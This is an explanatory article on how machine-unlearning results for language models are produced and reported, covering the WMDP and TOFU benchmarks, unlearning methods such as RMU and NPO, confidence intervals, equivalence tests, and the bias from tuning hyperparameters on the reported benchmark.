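# Hyperparameter tuning, checkpoint selection and statistical reporting in machine unlearning results

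## What does an unlearning result report, and what choices lie behind it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. The field grew out of privacy law, because people with the right to make a company delete their data may also want it removed from the company's models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have added other reasons for unlearning, chiefly to remove copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Deleting the unwanted data and retraining from scratch would solve the problem, but this is expensive for a large language model, and outside researchers rarely have the original training data. They instead alter the finished model's weights with a short extra round of training, then test what knowledge remains.

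An unlearning paper usually reports its final result as a drop in a test score. The forget set is the data or knowledge that the model should lose, and the retain set is what it should keep. The model's forget score is its performance on questions about the forget set, where lower usually means more forgetting. Its retain score is its performance on what it should keep. The retrained model is one trained from the start without the forget set, and an unlearned model ought to resemble it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library and comparison of unlearning methods, calls the retrained model the retain model.

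### Forgetting examples and forgetting a field

Some unlearning work aims to remove specific training examples, such as 400 question-answer pairs or a set of novels. Success then has a definite meaning, because researchers can compare the result with a model trained without those examples. Other work aims to remove a whole field of knowledge, such as the engineering of dangerous viruses. Dorna and colleagues call this open-ended unlearning. Here nobody has a list of the documents from which the model learned its virology, retraining without them would be too expensive, and the benchmark questions are only a sample from the field. The forget score therefore matters only as evidence of how the model would answer other questions in the field. A model that lost only the answers to the benchmark questions would get an excellent score while keeping almost all of its virology knowledge.

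### The benchmarks

The usual test for unlearning a field of knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released with their own unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so the chance level is 25%. Experts wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing the hazardous knowledge itself would have defeated the purpose. The retain score, reported alongside the WMDP score, is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across school and university subjects. Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity because they doubted that removing the chemistry knowledge was worth the loss of general ability.

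For biology they trained on research papers from the database PubMed, and for cybersecurity on passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that matched a list of search terms. They did not train on the test questions, but the training text is not fully separate from the test, because the PubMed collection includes the papers that the question writers worked from.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of known examples. The language model GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. A model is trained on these pairs and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%), which comes to 40, 200 or 400 pairs. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learnt about them from these pairs. The retrained model takes little compute to make because it is trained only on the remaining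 authors.

TOFU's two headline numbers need some unpacking. For each forget question Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows the fact gives a low ratio. They then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retrained model in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which asks whether two collections of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. The p-value of that test is the "forget quality". It runs the opposite way to most forget scores: a high value is good, because the test could not tell the two models apart. Model utility, the retain score, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three measures each on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts about the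 world.

MUSE tests how well a model forgets news articles or books it was fine-tuned on. It measures whether the model still reproduces the text word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an attacker could tell that the text was in the training data.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured how much the field relies on tests of this kind. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public reading list, 82% evaluated with a set of forget questions and a set of retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%, and the five most popular benchmarks in almost half. They note that the reading list has its own biases, and the count covers only 2024, the year TOFU and WMDP came out. Researchers still seem to rely on these benchmarks, though. Dorna and colleagues built their library around TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used,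 and a method paper from April 2026, discussed below, tests on TOFU and WMDP. Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested on WMDP alone, despite Li and colleagues' warning that doing so might give a false sense of safety. They also worry that such benchmarks encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test questions.

### The methods and their settings

Most of the methods that recur in these papers briefly fine-tune the model with an unusual loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize. One part of the loss damages the model's knowledge of the forget set, and another part protects the rest of what it knows.

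The simplest is gradient ascent with a retain term, or GradDiff. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error on a text. GradDiff raises it on forget data and lowers it on retain data:

loss = −γ × (error on forget data) + α × (error on retain data)

The weights γ and α set the balance between the terms. Prediction error has no upper limit, so the first term can fall indefinitely, and training for too long wrecks the model.

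Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the pressure to forget as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. Its loss is (2/β) × log(1 + r^β) plus the same retain term as before, where r is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. As r falls toward zero, the forget term flattens, and β controls how soon. When the unwanted answer has a tenth of its original probability, the forgetting gradient is 94% as strong as that of gradient ascent if β is 0.05, and 48% as strong if β is 0.5. SimNPO replaces the comparison with the original model with a fixed offset, δ, and corrects for answer length.

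Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues released with WMDP, applies its loss to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the network, rather than to its answers. They pick a layer and draw one random direction u of length 1, which stays fixed for the whole run. On forget text, the loss pulls the activations toward c × u, where c is a large number. On retain text (Wikipedia passages in their case), it keeps the activations close to those of the original model, with weight α. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. An earlier version steered toward a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, but they dropped this direction after finding that it hardly mattered and that the effect came from making the activations large.

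Each of these settings is a hyperparameter, a value that the researcher sets and training does not change. Every method also has two more, the learning rate and the number of training steps. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. Dorna and colleagues allowed each method up to 27 trials on TOFU, and the values they list give the following numbers of configurations.

| Method | Settings varied | Values tried | Configurations |
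|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | learning rate, α | 5 × 4 | 20 |
| NPO | learning rate, α, β | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| SimNPO | learning rate, β, δ, a loss weight | 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 24 |
| RMU | learning rate, c, layer | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |

### From run to table row

In the WMDP paper, for example, applying RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters, cuts biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU accuracy falls from 58.1% to 57.1%. Producing these numbers involved several decisions, most of which could have made the result look better or worse.

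The first choice is the base model. A model that knows more before unlearning can drop further. In biology, the larger Yi-34B fell 44.6 points, from 75.3% to 30.7%, while Zephyr fell 32.5 points, though the two finished within half a point of each other. Reporting the size of the drop therefore favors a knowledgeable starting model. The cybersecurity questions leave little room for a large drop, since Zephyr began only 19 points above chance on them.

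Li and colleagues searched over the layer, from the third to the last, and over 150, 300 or 500 training batches. Zephyr has 32 layers, so crossing the two settings would take about 90 runs before any change to α or c. They chose layer 7, α = 1,200 and c = 6.5 for Zephyr, and layer 15, α = 350 and c = 300 for Yi-34B, which suggests that defaults don't carry over between models and some search is unavoidable. The search can still favour the new method, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good its configuration is, and because rival methods may get a poorer search. LLMU and SSD had 36 configurations each, and SCRUB had 18 plus a few extra runs with shorter training. SSD and SCRUB began as methods for image classifiers, so it was unclear which ranges would suit a language model, and the team chose SSD's after some manual exploration. If a baseline's good settings lay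 outside its grid, its result reflects a poor search as much as a poor method.

Each run can also be saved at many points, and the weights saved at any one of them are called a checkpoint. Searching over 150, 300 and 500 batches is already a choice among stopping points. That choice can matter a lot. When Li and colleagues tracked RMU on Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text grew sharply after around 200 steps, so this change would fall between checkpoints saved at 150 and 300 steps. A researcher who saves and scores ten checkpoints per run has ten times as many candidates to pick from, even if the paper lists only the hyperparameter grid.

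Scoring is mostly mechanical. The evaluation software shows the model a question and takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D gets the highest score as its answer. The number of questions limits how precise the percentage can be. But a paper also chooses which retain score to report. Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell by one point, while its score on the virology section fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and its score on the computer security section fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. Li and colleagues report these figures and say that their method removes too much. If they had reported only the average, unlearning would have seemed to do almost no damage to the model's other knowledge.

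Good practice elsewhere in machine learning is to choose among scored configurations and checkpoints on a validation set, then report the winner's results on a separate test set. The WMDP paper's description of the RMU search gives the winning values but no rule for choosing them. A plot of the search shows WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy, the same two quantities as in the results table.

The 2026 method paper is more explicit about its rule. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, propose a variant of gradient ascent that presses hardest on the words where the model is least certain. On TOFU they score every configuration by a product,

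aggregate = −log(forget quality) × percentage loss of model utility

where lower is better. They discard configurations that barely forgot or that ruined the model, and the one with the lowest product goes into the table. For their method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, asked to forget 10% of the authors, that was 0.492 × 3.471, or about 1.71. Both factors come from TOFU's own evaluation, and both appear in the table along with their product, so the numbers that chose the winner are also the numbers that announce it.

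On WMDP the same team instead chose each competing method's configuration so that its MMLU accuracy came out close to 35%, down from 45.04% for the untouched model, and then compared forget scores. Matching the retain score is sensible, since otherwise a method can look better at forgetting just by doing more damage. But the team still had to choose where to match, and a ten-point loss of general knowledge is large. The match is also loose, with reported MMLU accuracy ranging from 34.30% to 36.16% while biology accuracy ranges only from 36.45% to 40.61%. The method that leads at 35% may not lead at 43%, where someone might want to use the model.

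The reader sees one row with one figure per column. Neither the Zephyr row nor the rows from Koh and colleagues include a range. A range would be useful for RMU because the direction u is random, so a new unlearning seed (the random number that fixes the run) would draw a different u and produce a somewhat different model.

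## How precise is a forgetting score from a few hundred or a thousand questions?

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr's biology accuracy was 31.2%, or about 397 correct answers out of 1,273. Another 1,273 questions on the same topics would have produced a slightly different count. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation.

Suppose that the model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly. Score a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so that the average is p. A right answer, which has probability p, lies 1 − p above the average, and a wrong answer, which has probability 1 − p, lies p below it. The variance of one answer, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

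p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and taking the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When p = 30%, the numerator p(1 − p) is 0.21. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so the standard error is √(0.21/1,273), or 1.28 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, to each side.

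| Question set | Questions | Standard error at 30% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987 | 1.0 points | ±2.0 points |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 | 2.3 | ±4.4 |
| Any 100 questions | 100 | 4.6 | ±9.0 |

Because n sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, that the formula assumes the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection. This assumption suits the unlearning of a whole field. It also means that an interval makes sense even when the software picks the highest-scoring letter and the same model would get the same score every time, because the interval describes how the score would change with other questions. The interval leaves out the variation between unlearning runs and the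 advantage gained by reporting the best of several scores.

For WMDP the assumption is generous, because Li and colleagues left the most hazardous material out of the questions. If unlearning affects that material differently, the standard error does not capture the difference, so ±2.5 points is best read as a minimum for the uncertainty.

### Fewer useful questions than the total

Some questions on WMDP-Bio test very little biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, and they wanted a test that a model could not pass by clever guessing. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. When they showed three large models the four options without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right option on 405 questions, 32% of the set. O'Brien and colleagues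 removed these and kept the other 868 as their robust subset.

Another version never shows the model the options side by side. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, corrects for length, and picks the most probable. Questions with options such as "all of the above" don't work in this format, so 197 were removed and 1,076 remained.

At 30% accuracy the interval grows from ±2.5 points on the full set to ±2.7 on the 1,076 questions and ±3.0 on the 868. That loss of precision seems acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.79% on the full set and 43.20% on the robust subset, so the shortcuts had added almost ten points, far more than the half point of lost precision. But small differences between models become harder to detect. Their stronger data filter scored lower, which is better, than the weaker one on all questions (39.91%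 to 41.16%) but higher on the robust subset (34.68% to 33.87%). If the scores are treated as independent, the intervals on these differences are about ±3.8 and ±4.5 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

Grouping questions by topic reduces the effective number further. If a model knows one fact about an invented TOFU author, it probably knows others, so 20 questions about that author give less information than 20 questions about 20 authors. If answers about the same author have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and 200 questions about ten authors give as much information as 69 independent ones. The smallest TOFU task has 40 questions but only two authors, too few to estimate how much authors differ.

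Miller measured the effect on real tests by computing clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each group of questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a school mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. WMDP-Bio may have the same problem, because several questions could come from one paper. O'Brien and colleagues note that its makers did not publish which paper each question came from, so outsiders can't cluster by paper.

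### Scores near zero, and a cheaper way to gain precision

The ± formula fails at the extremes. If a model reproduces none of 40 forgotten answers, p is 0, the standard error is 0, and the interval has no width, as though 40 questions had proved that the model could never reproduce one. The Wilson interval avoids this. Instead of computing the standard error at the observed score, it collects every true value of p under which the observed score would be unsurprising. With z = 1.96 it runs over

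[ p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 right out of 40, the Wilson interval is 0% to 8.8%. For 30 out of 100, it is 21.9% to 39.6%, slightly higher than the 21.0% to 39.0% from the simple formula. For a score of 30% on 1,273 questions, the two intervals agree to about a tenth of a percentage point, so the Wilson interval matters mainly for small forget sets and for tests of free-form answers, where successful forgetting means a score near zero.

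The scoring method also affects precision. Taking the model's top letter turns every question into a 0 or a 1, even when another option had almost the same probability. Miller recommends instead using the probability that the model gives to the right answer, where the software makes it available. Suppose an unlearned model gives the right letter a probability of about 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. On WMDP-Chem, the standard error of the average probability would be half a point, against 2.1 points for the top-letter score. The average probability isn't the same quantity as accuracy, though, so a paper would need to report both to stay comparable with earlier results.

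### Comparing two methods on the same questions

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) proposes GUARD-IT, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and rotates its activations when a question resembles the forget set. On WMDP-Cyber it lowers Zephyr's accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, compared with 28.20% for RMU. The 1.73-point difference is about 34 questions.

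If the two scores were independent, with standard errors of 0.99 and 1.01 points, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.99² + 1.01²), or 1.41 points. The interval on GUARD-IT's lead would then run from −1.0 to 4.5 points, which includes zero.

The scores aren't independent, however, if both models answered the same questions, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

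√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

where the correlation is between the two models' scores question by question. At a correlation of 0.5 the standard error of GUARD-IT's lead would fall from 1.41 points to 1.0.

When answers are scored right or wrong, a paired comparison of two models depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test checks whether these split evenly between the models. If the answers of GUARD-IT and RMU were unrelated, they would disagree in this way on about 790 of the 1,987 questions, and a lead of 34 questions would not be statistically significant. If they disagreed on fewer than about 300, the same lead would be significant. The two percentages alone can't distinguish these cases.

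Settling this requires each model's answer to each question, which can't be recovered from the published percentages, and the same prompt and scoring software for both models. Even the unmodified Zephyr scores 43.10% in Turani and colleagues' comparison and 44.0% in Li and colleagues' original, a 0.9-point difference that is half as large as the lead. Pairing may also help less after unlearning than before, because two models that are mostly guessing may guess differently.

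Researchers can do the same arithmetic before an experiment to find how small a gap it could detect. For two independent scores near 30% on WMDP-Bio, the true gap must be about 5 points for the measured difference to have an 80% chance of being significant. If the scores are paired with a correlation of 0.5, about 3.6 points is enough.

*K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark for models that act as agents, includes this planning. It uses paired McNemar tests, fixed before the evaluation, on 200 queries in each of three runs. By its own calculation, the 600 pairs give more than a 95% chance of detecting a 30% relative reduction in leaks, assuming a correlation of 0.7. It also applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms when researchers run many tests at once. However, if the three runs use the same 200 queries, the 600 pairs aren't independent, and Miller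 warns against treating repeated answers to one question as separate questions.

### Showing that a model is at chance

Papers often treat 25% on WMDP as the goal, as *TULIP* (2026) does. But a score that doesn't differ significantly from 25% doesn't show that the model is guessing.

A test of whether a model's score differs from chance starts by assuming that the model is guessing. With too few questions, the test may not find enough evidence to reject that assumption even when it is false. If a model scores 33% on 100 four-option questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 42%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing. With the same score on 1,273 questions, the interval is 30% to 36%, so the model is clearly above chance. A researcher could therefore get a finding of "no significant difference from chance" by using fewer questions.

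We can estimate how much knowledge the wider interval allows for by assuming that the model knows some share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then 25% + 75% × k, so a score of 33% corresponds to knowing about 11% of the answers, and 42% to about 23%.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that accuracy differs from chance by more than a set margin. The researcher chooses this margin in advance as the largest difference that would not matter. With a margin of 3 points, which corresponds to knowing 4% of the answers, the test assumes that true accuracy lies outside 22% to 28%. The researcher must then reject both "28% or more" and "22% or less", each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% interval, 1.645 standard errors to each side, lies entirely between 22% and 28%. The lower limit matters because a model that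 scores well below chance is avoiding right answers, which it could hardly do without some trace of the knowledge.

With a 3-point margin, a score passes only if its whole 90% interval lies between 22% and 28%. Near chance, the interval on WMDP-Bio is ±2.0 points, so only scores between about 24% and 26% would pass. On WMDP-Cyber, scores from 23.6% to 26.4% would pass. On WMDP-Chem the interval is ±3.5 points, so even a score of exactly 25% would fail. Having fewer questions makes it harder to support the claim that a model is at chance, as it should. The margin has to be fixed in advance because, after seeing a score of 29%, it is easy to decide that 6 points was always acceptable.

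The right target may also not be 25%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were trained on data with most hazardous biology removed, still scored about 40% on the full WMDP-Bio set and 34% on the robust subset. A model that doesn't know the field can still pick out an option that is longer or more plausible. A filtered model is closer to a retrained model than one that guesses at random. Where a filtered model exists, a better equivalence test would put the margin around its score.

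### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU has a retrained model, and forget quality compares the unlearned model with it. Each model has one truth ratio for each of the n forget questions, and Maini and colleagues turn the two lists of ratios into a p-value in three steps.

1. For each list, draw the cumulative curve, which shows for every value x the share of truth ratios at or below x.
2. Find the largest vertical distance between the two curves. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, which lies between 0 (identical curves) and 1 (lists that do not overlap).
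3. Convert D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists were independent draws from one distribution.

Maini and colleagues treat the models as distinguishable when the p-value is below 0.05. Like them, most later work treats a high p-value as success. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), for example, describes a higher p-value as a sign of more complete forgetting.

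This is the same reversal as with chance level: a failure to find a difference counts as success, and the test finds differences more easily when it has more data. The formula for the p-value shows how strongly the result depends on n. With two lists of equal length, the approximation in Maini and colleagues' appendix reduces to

p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

The formula 2 × exp(−nD²) is the first term of the series 2 × [exp(−nD²) − exp(−4nD²) + exp(−9nD²) − …]. The later terms matter when p is large. The next comparison keeps the gap at D = 0.15 and changes only the number of questions.

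| Forget questions | n × D² | p-value at D = 0.15 | Largest gap that still passes 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 40 (TOFU 1%) | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 200 (TOFU 5%) | 4.5 | 0.022 | 0.135 |
| 400 (TOFU 10%) | 9 | 0.00025 | 0.095 |

At 40 questions, the first term alone would give 0.81 and an exact count gives 0.766, so the full series is accurate enough. An unlearned model with the same gap passes comfortably on the smallest TOFU task and fails on the other two. The 20-question row applies to *TULIP*, which computes forget quality the same way after removing 20 question-answer pairs about one sales contract. With that few questions, two curves can be 0.40 apart and still pass.

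A control reported by Turani and colleagues shows the effect. It doesn't try to unlearn, and instead adds an instruction to refuse when a question resembles the forget set. Its forget quality is 3.0 × 10⁻³ on the 1% task and 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the 5% task. Working back from these p-values with the exact formula gives gaps of 16 questions in 40 and 78 in 200, or 0.40 and 0.39. The control behaves almost identically on the two tasks, but its forget quality differs by a factor of about fifty billion.

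GUARD-IT's p-value falls from 0.77 to 1.4 × 10⁻³. Here the gap did grow, from 0.15 to 0.19, but the p-value would have fallen to about 0.02 even if the gap had stayed at 0.15. Turani and colleagues attribute the general fall in p-values to the greater statistical power of a sample five times larger.

High values are just as easy to misread. *Nullify* (2026), another method that steers activations instead of retraining, reports 0.96 on the 5% task and 0.58 on the 10% task, and presents both as showing that the model is again indistinguishable from the retrained one. The corresponding gaps are nearly equal, at 0.050 and 0.055, although the scores make forgetting look noticeably better on the smaller task. In both cases the truth ratios centre about 0.04 below those of the retrained model.

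With 40 questions, the p-value can also take only certain values, because D moves in steps of 1/40. A gap of 5 questions gives a p-value of 0.92, a gap of 6 gives 0.77, and a gap of 7 gives 0.58. GUARD-IT's two scores on the 1% task, 0.77 with a one-billion-parameter Llama and 0.92 with a three-billion-parameter Llama, therefore correspond to gaps that differ by one question.

The test also treats the two lists as independent samples, but both models answer the same forget questions, and a question with a high truth ratio in one model is likely to have a high one in the other. The gap therefore tends to be smaller than for independent lists, which raises the p-value. Maini and colleagues' sanity checks are consistent with this. They compared three models trained on different shares of the retained authors, which ought to be indistinguishable, and obtained six p-values between 0.77 and 0.99,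 whereas p-values for independent lists from one distribution would be spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1. Six comparisons among three models aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the usual 0.05 threshold is easier to pass than it looks.

One pair of these reference models differed by 6 questions in 40, the same gap as GUARD-IT's on the one-billion model. That is a fair result for GUARD-IT, and the comparison is more informative than saying that 0.77 exceeds 0.05.

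A high p-value doesn't establish that the model still works, either. A model that outputs gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of the retrained model. Maini and colleagues warned of this and relied on model utility to detect it. In Turani and colleagues' comparison, a rival method scored 0.58 on the 1% task, but an automatic gibberish detector gave its answers an average probability of 0.42 of being clean text, compared with 0.84 for GUARD-IT.

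*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares the probabilities that unlearned and retrained models give to the original answers and to reworded ones, and finds that forget quality depends significantly on which answers are used. Asking more questions would not fix this, since it would only make the score for the chosen wording more precise.

Evaluations other than TOFU also depend on sample size. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) tests image classifiers, using the activations of a late layer to judge a group of images together. Its detection score improves in every setting as the group grows from 400 to 2,000 images. This helps an auditor looking for leftover training data, but it is a problem when unlearning counts as successful if the test detects nothing, because a smaller test then makes the results look better.

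The simplest fix is to report D itself, with n and an interval. As a rough guide, the 95% margin around an observed gap is 0.30 with 40 questions, 0.14 with 200 and 0.10 with 400. The margin is somewhat smaller if the calculation accounts for the shared questions, and larger if it accounts for questions being grouped by author. A gap of 0.15 on the 1% task, which has 40 questions, is compatible with a true gap anywhere from 0 to about 0.45. Papers could then run an equivalence test, with the equivalence margin taken from the gaps between several retrained models. If that margin were 0.2, by the same rough calculation no method could pass on 40 questions, even with a perfect match, while on 400 questions a method would pass with an observed gap below about 0.1.

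## What happens when hyperparameters are tuned on the benchmark that is then reported?

Every unlearning method needs some search over its settings, with a score to rank the candidates. Several recent papers compute that score on the same questions they use for the reported results. This can inflate the results, because the winning configuration tends to be one whose chance errors fell in its favor. The search can also select a configuration that fits those particular questions rather than the knowledge they test. Using more questions would reduce the inflation from chance but would not fix this second problem.

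Researchers have a practical reason to look at the benchmark early. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the training loss and the test scores while unlearning 10% of the TOFU authors from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The loss moved steadily in one direction while the test scores first improved and then got worse, so the loss was a poor guide to when a run had gone too far. In ordinary training, by contrast, a falling loss is a fair sign that the model is getting better. Scoring also takes less time than training. One GradDiff run on that model took 10.45 minutes, the full set of metrics 2.67 minutes, and the single metric that guided the search about three seconds.

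### How papers chose their settings

Koh and colleagues, who rank configurations by the product of forget quality and lost utility, tuned the weight of the forgetting loss separately for each combination of eight methods, three models and three forget splits. They chose each of the 72 weights using the same two TOFU scores that they report in the results table. They list only the selected values. For their own method on WMDP, they give a temperature of 1.2 in the table of settings and 1.0 in the text, so it is unclear which one produced the published row.

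Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, study variants of RMU that steer hazardous text along a meaningful direction, such as one associated with truthful answers. For eight baselines, they tried a grid of retain weights on two models and kept the best pairs "measured on MMLU and WMDP", the same benchmarks they report. For their own variants, they searched over the retain weight and the steering coefficient c, but don't state which score they used to choose the values. They built the truthfulness direction from half of the truthfulness questions and tested it on the other half, but they describe no such split for choosing c. This matters less than it would in a paper claiming a better unlearning method, because they present the variants as a way to test a hypothesis about side effects.

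The evidence about RMU is thinner, because Li and colleagues state no rule for picking the winning settings. They may have chosen from their plot of WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy, which would mean they tuned on the WMDP questions, but they may also have used another procedure. Their values have since become defaults. Dang and colleagues, for example, run RMU with c = 6.5 and steer at layer 7, as Li and colleagues did on Zephyr. So even a published default may have been tuned on the same benchmark.

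Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, hand the whole search to a program. A language model with four billion parameters writes loss functions as computer code, each with its own number of training epochs. The program trains the target model with each loss, scores the result and returns the best losses to the language model for revision, together with their training curves and full evaluation results. It starts from 10 losses, keeps 5 and writes 5 variants of each, then keeps 3 of those 25 and writes 10 variants of each. One search therefore tries 65 losses. The score that ranks them is

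search score = ½ × utility + ½ × forgetting

where "forgetting" averages the benchmark's forget metrics, rescaled so that higher means more forgotten. The results tables show the individual metrics instead of this average, but the numbers come from the same evaluation of the same benchmark. In setting out the method, Batorski and Swoboda mention no separate questions for the search.

### What luck alone contributes

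Suppose a researcher tries k configurations that are all equally good, with the same true accuracy. Their measured scores still differ by chance, with standard error σ, and the researcher reports the lowest one. To find how far below the truth it tends to fall, measure each error in standard errors and treat the errors as independent draws from a normal curve. The chance that one score lies no more than x standard errors below the truth is Φ(x), the area under the curve to the left of x. The chance that this holds for all k scores is Φ(x)^k. The average shortfall of the lowest score is therefore

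E_k = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the height of the normal curve and the integral runs over all values of x. For one configuration E_k is 0, for two it is 0.56, and it then grows slowly, always staying below √(2 ln k). The next table gives the resulting bias in percentage points at a true accuracy of 30%. Only the sizes of the searches come from the papers, and several of those searches ran on TOFU instead of WMDP.

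| k | A search of that size | E_k | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yang and colleagues, runs per method | 1.35 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | Dorna and colleagues, GradDiff | 1.87 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 27 | Dorna and colleagues, NPO or RMU | 2.00 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 65 | Batorski and Swoboda, one search | 2.35 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 90 | Li and colleagues, RMU layers × batch counts | 2.47 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

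A team that tests 27 configurations, each with a true accuracy of 30% on WMDP-Bio, and reports the lowest score should expect to get a figure of about 27.4%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around that score misses the true accuracy about half the time. Each score has a 2.5% chance of landing more than 1.96 standard errors below the truth, so the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%.

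These figures assume independent errors, and real errors overlap because every configuration answers the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, they are easy for all the models. Let ρ be the correlation between two configurations' errors. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part and a private part:

error = √ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (private part)

The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it can't change which configuration wins, and on average it is zero. Only the private parts compete, which gives

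expected bias = E_k × √(1 − ρ) × σ

For 27 configurations on WMDP-Bio, the bias falls from 2.6 points to 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and to 0.8 if ρ is 0.9.

A simple model suggests how large ρ is near chance. Suppose that two unlearned models still know the same share s of the answers and guess the rest independently. Both are right on every known question and on one in sixteen of the others. Subtracting the product of their accuracies leaves a covariance of (9/16) × s(1 − s). Each model's variance is p(1 − p) with p = 1/4 + 3s/4, which comes to (3/16) × (1 + 3s)(1 − s). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

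ρ = 3s / (1 + 3s)

Before unlearning, Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 63.7%, which corresponds to s = 0.52 and ρ = 0.61. At 30% accuracy, s is about 0.07 and ρ is 0.17, so the bias from 27 configurations is still 2.3 points. ρ falls because unlearning removes the shared knowledge that makes two models' errors alike.

Assuming independent guesses is probably too pessimistic, because configurations that start from the same weights may share biases, such as favoring one letter or the longest option. For example, two broken models that always answer C agree on every question, so ρ is 1 and choosing between them can't improve the reported score by chance. Anyone who has saved the answers from a grid search can compute the actual ρ.

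The other doubtful assumption is that all the configurations are equally good. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, found that most of the RMU settings they tried either did nothing or damaged the model. Settings like these never contend for first place, so they lengthen the list without adding much luck. If the true accuracies in a grid vary with standard deviation τ, the expected luck in the winning score is

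E_k × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With 27 configurations on WMDP-Bio, luck accounts on average for 2.6 points of the winner's measured advantage when τ is 0, 1.8 points when τ equals the standard error, and 0.6 points when τ is 5 points. In the last case, the winner really is almost ten points better than the average configuration, so luck hardly matters.

Luck matters most when models have similar scores, as they usually do near random-guessing accuracy. Yang and colleagues tuned seven methods on WMDP with Zephyr. The tuned models' accuracies on the hazardous questions, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, ranged from 26.6% to 29.0%. Seven equally good models with independent errors would spread over about 2.2 points from the sampling of questions alone, so the 2.4-point range is close to what sampling error would produce. Their MMLU accuracies ranged from 44.4% to 52.6%. MMLU has about 14,000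 test questions and a standard error of about 0.4 points, so most of that range must reflect real differences between the models.

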